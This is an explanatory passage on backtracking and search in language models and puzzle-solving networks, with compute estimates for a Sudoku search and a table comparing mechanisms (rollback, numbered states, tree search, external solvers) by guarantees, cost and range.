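When the researchers randomly disturbed the hidden state of runs that had gone wrong, none recovered. Random disturbances at the very start rescued far more runs, but their effect dropped sharply after only two updates. Restarting with a new guess matters because it carries over nothing from the failed run, so it gives the exact return that writing "let me try something else" lacks.

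The search took about 1.14 trillion arithmetic operations per Sudoku. A language model that used 100 billion parameters for each token would need very roughly 200 billion operations per token, so the entire search takes about as much computation as generating six tokens. But the researchers trained separate networks for each kind of puzzle, and a Sudoku network can do nothing else. The search also keeps only its best few guesses at each level and relies on the network to fill in the rest, so failing to find an answer doesn't prove that none exists.

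### Guarantees, cost and range

| Mechanism | Return to an earlier state | Memory | Can it establish "no solution"? | Cost | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain written search | The model copies the state and may make errors | Grows with every step | Only if the model makes no mistake in any branch | One long trace | Anything the model can write about |
| Rollback with a verdict or note | Exact | Grows with depth | Only if every verdict is right | As many tokens, but cheaper ones | So far, puzzles with clear branches |
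| Numbered states | The model names the state exactly but writes new ones itself | Grows with every step | Only if the model makes no mistake in any branch | Fewer states tried | So far, puzzles with compact states |
| Outside tree search | Exact | Tree in ordinary memory | No, if it samples moves or drops states by score | Often several times best-of-n | Tasks with a good verifier |
| Solver that the model calls | Exact | The solver's own | Yes, for the problem as the model stated it | Little for the search itself, more for stating the problem | Problems with a formal statement |
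| Small network with guesses | Exact restart | Fixed, plus a short list of guesses | No | Equivalent to a few tokens per puzzle, after separate training | One kind of puzzle per network |

The mechanisms with the strongest guarantees need the most precise description of a state. PENCIL can use a less precise one because it restores the text that came before the call, but the model then has to select which results to keep.

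The column on "no solution" also rests on less evidence than the others. Half of the 3-SAT and QBF formulas in the PENCIL experiments had a negative answer, but researchers tested most of the other mechanisms only on solvable problems. High scores on those problems show that a mechanism helps a model find an answer, but not how often the model would wrongly report that there is none.
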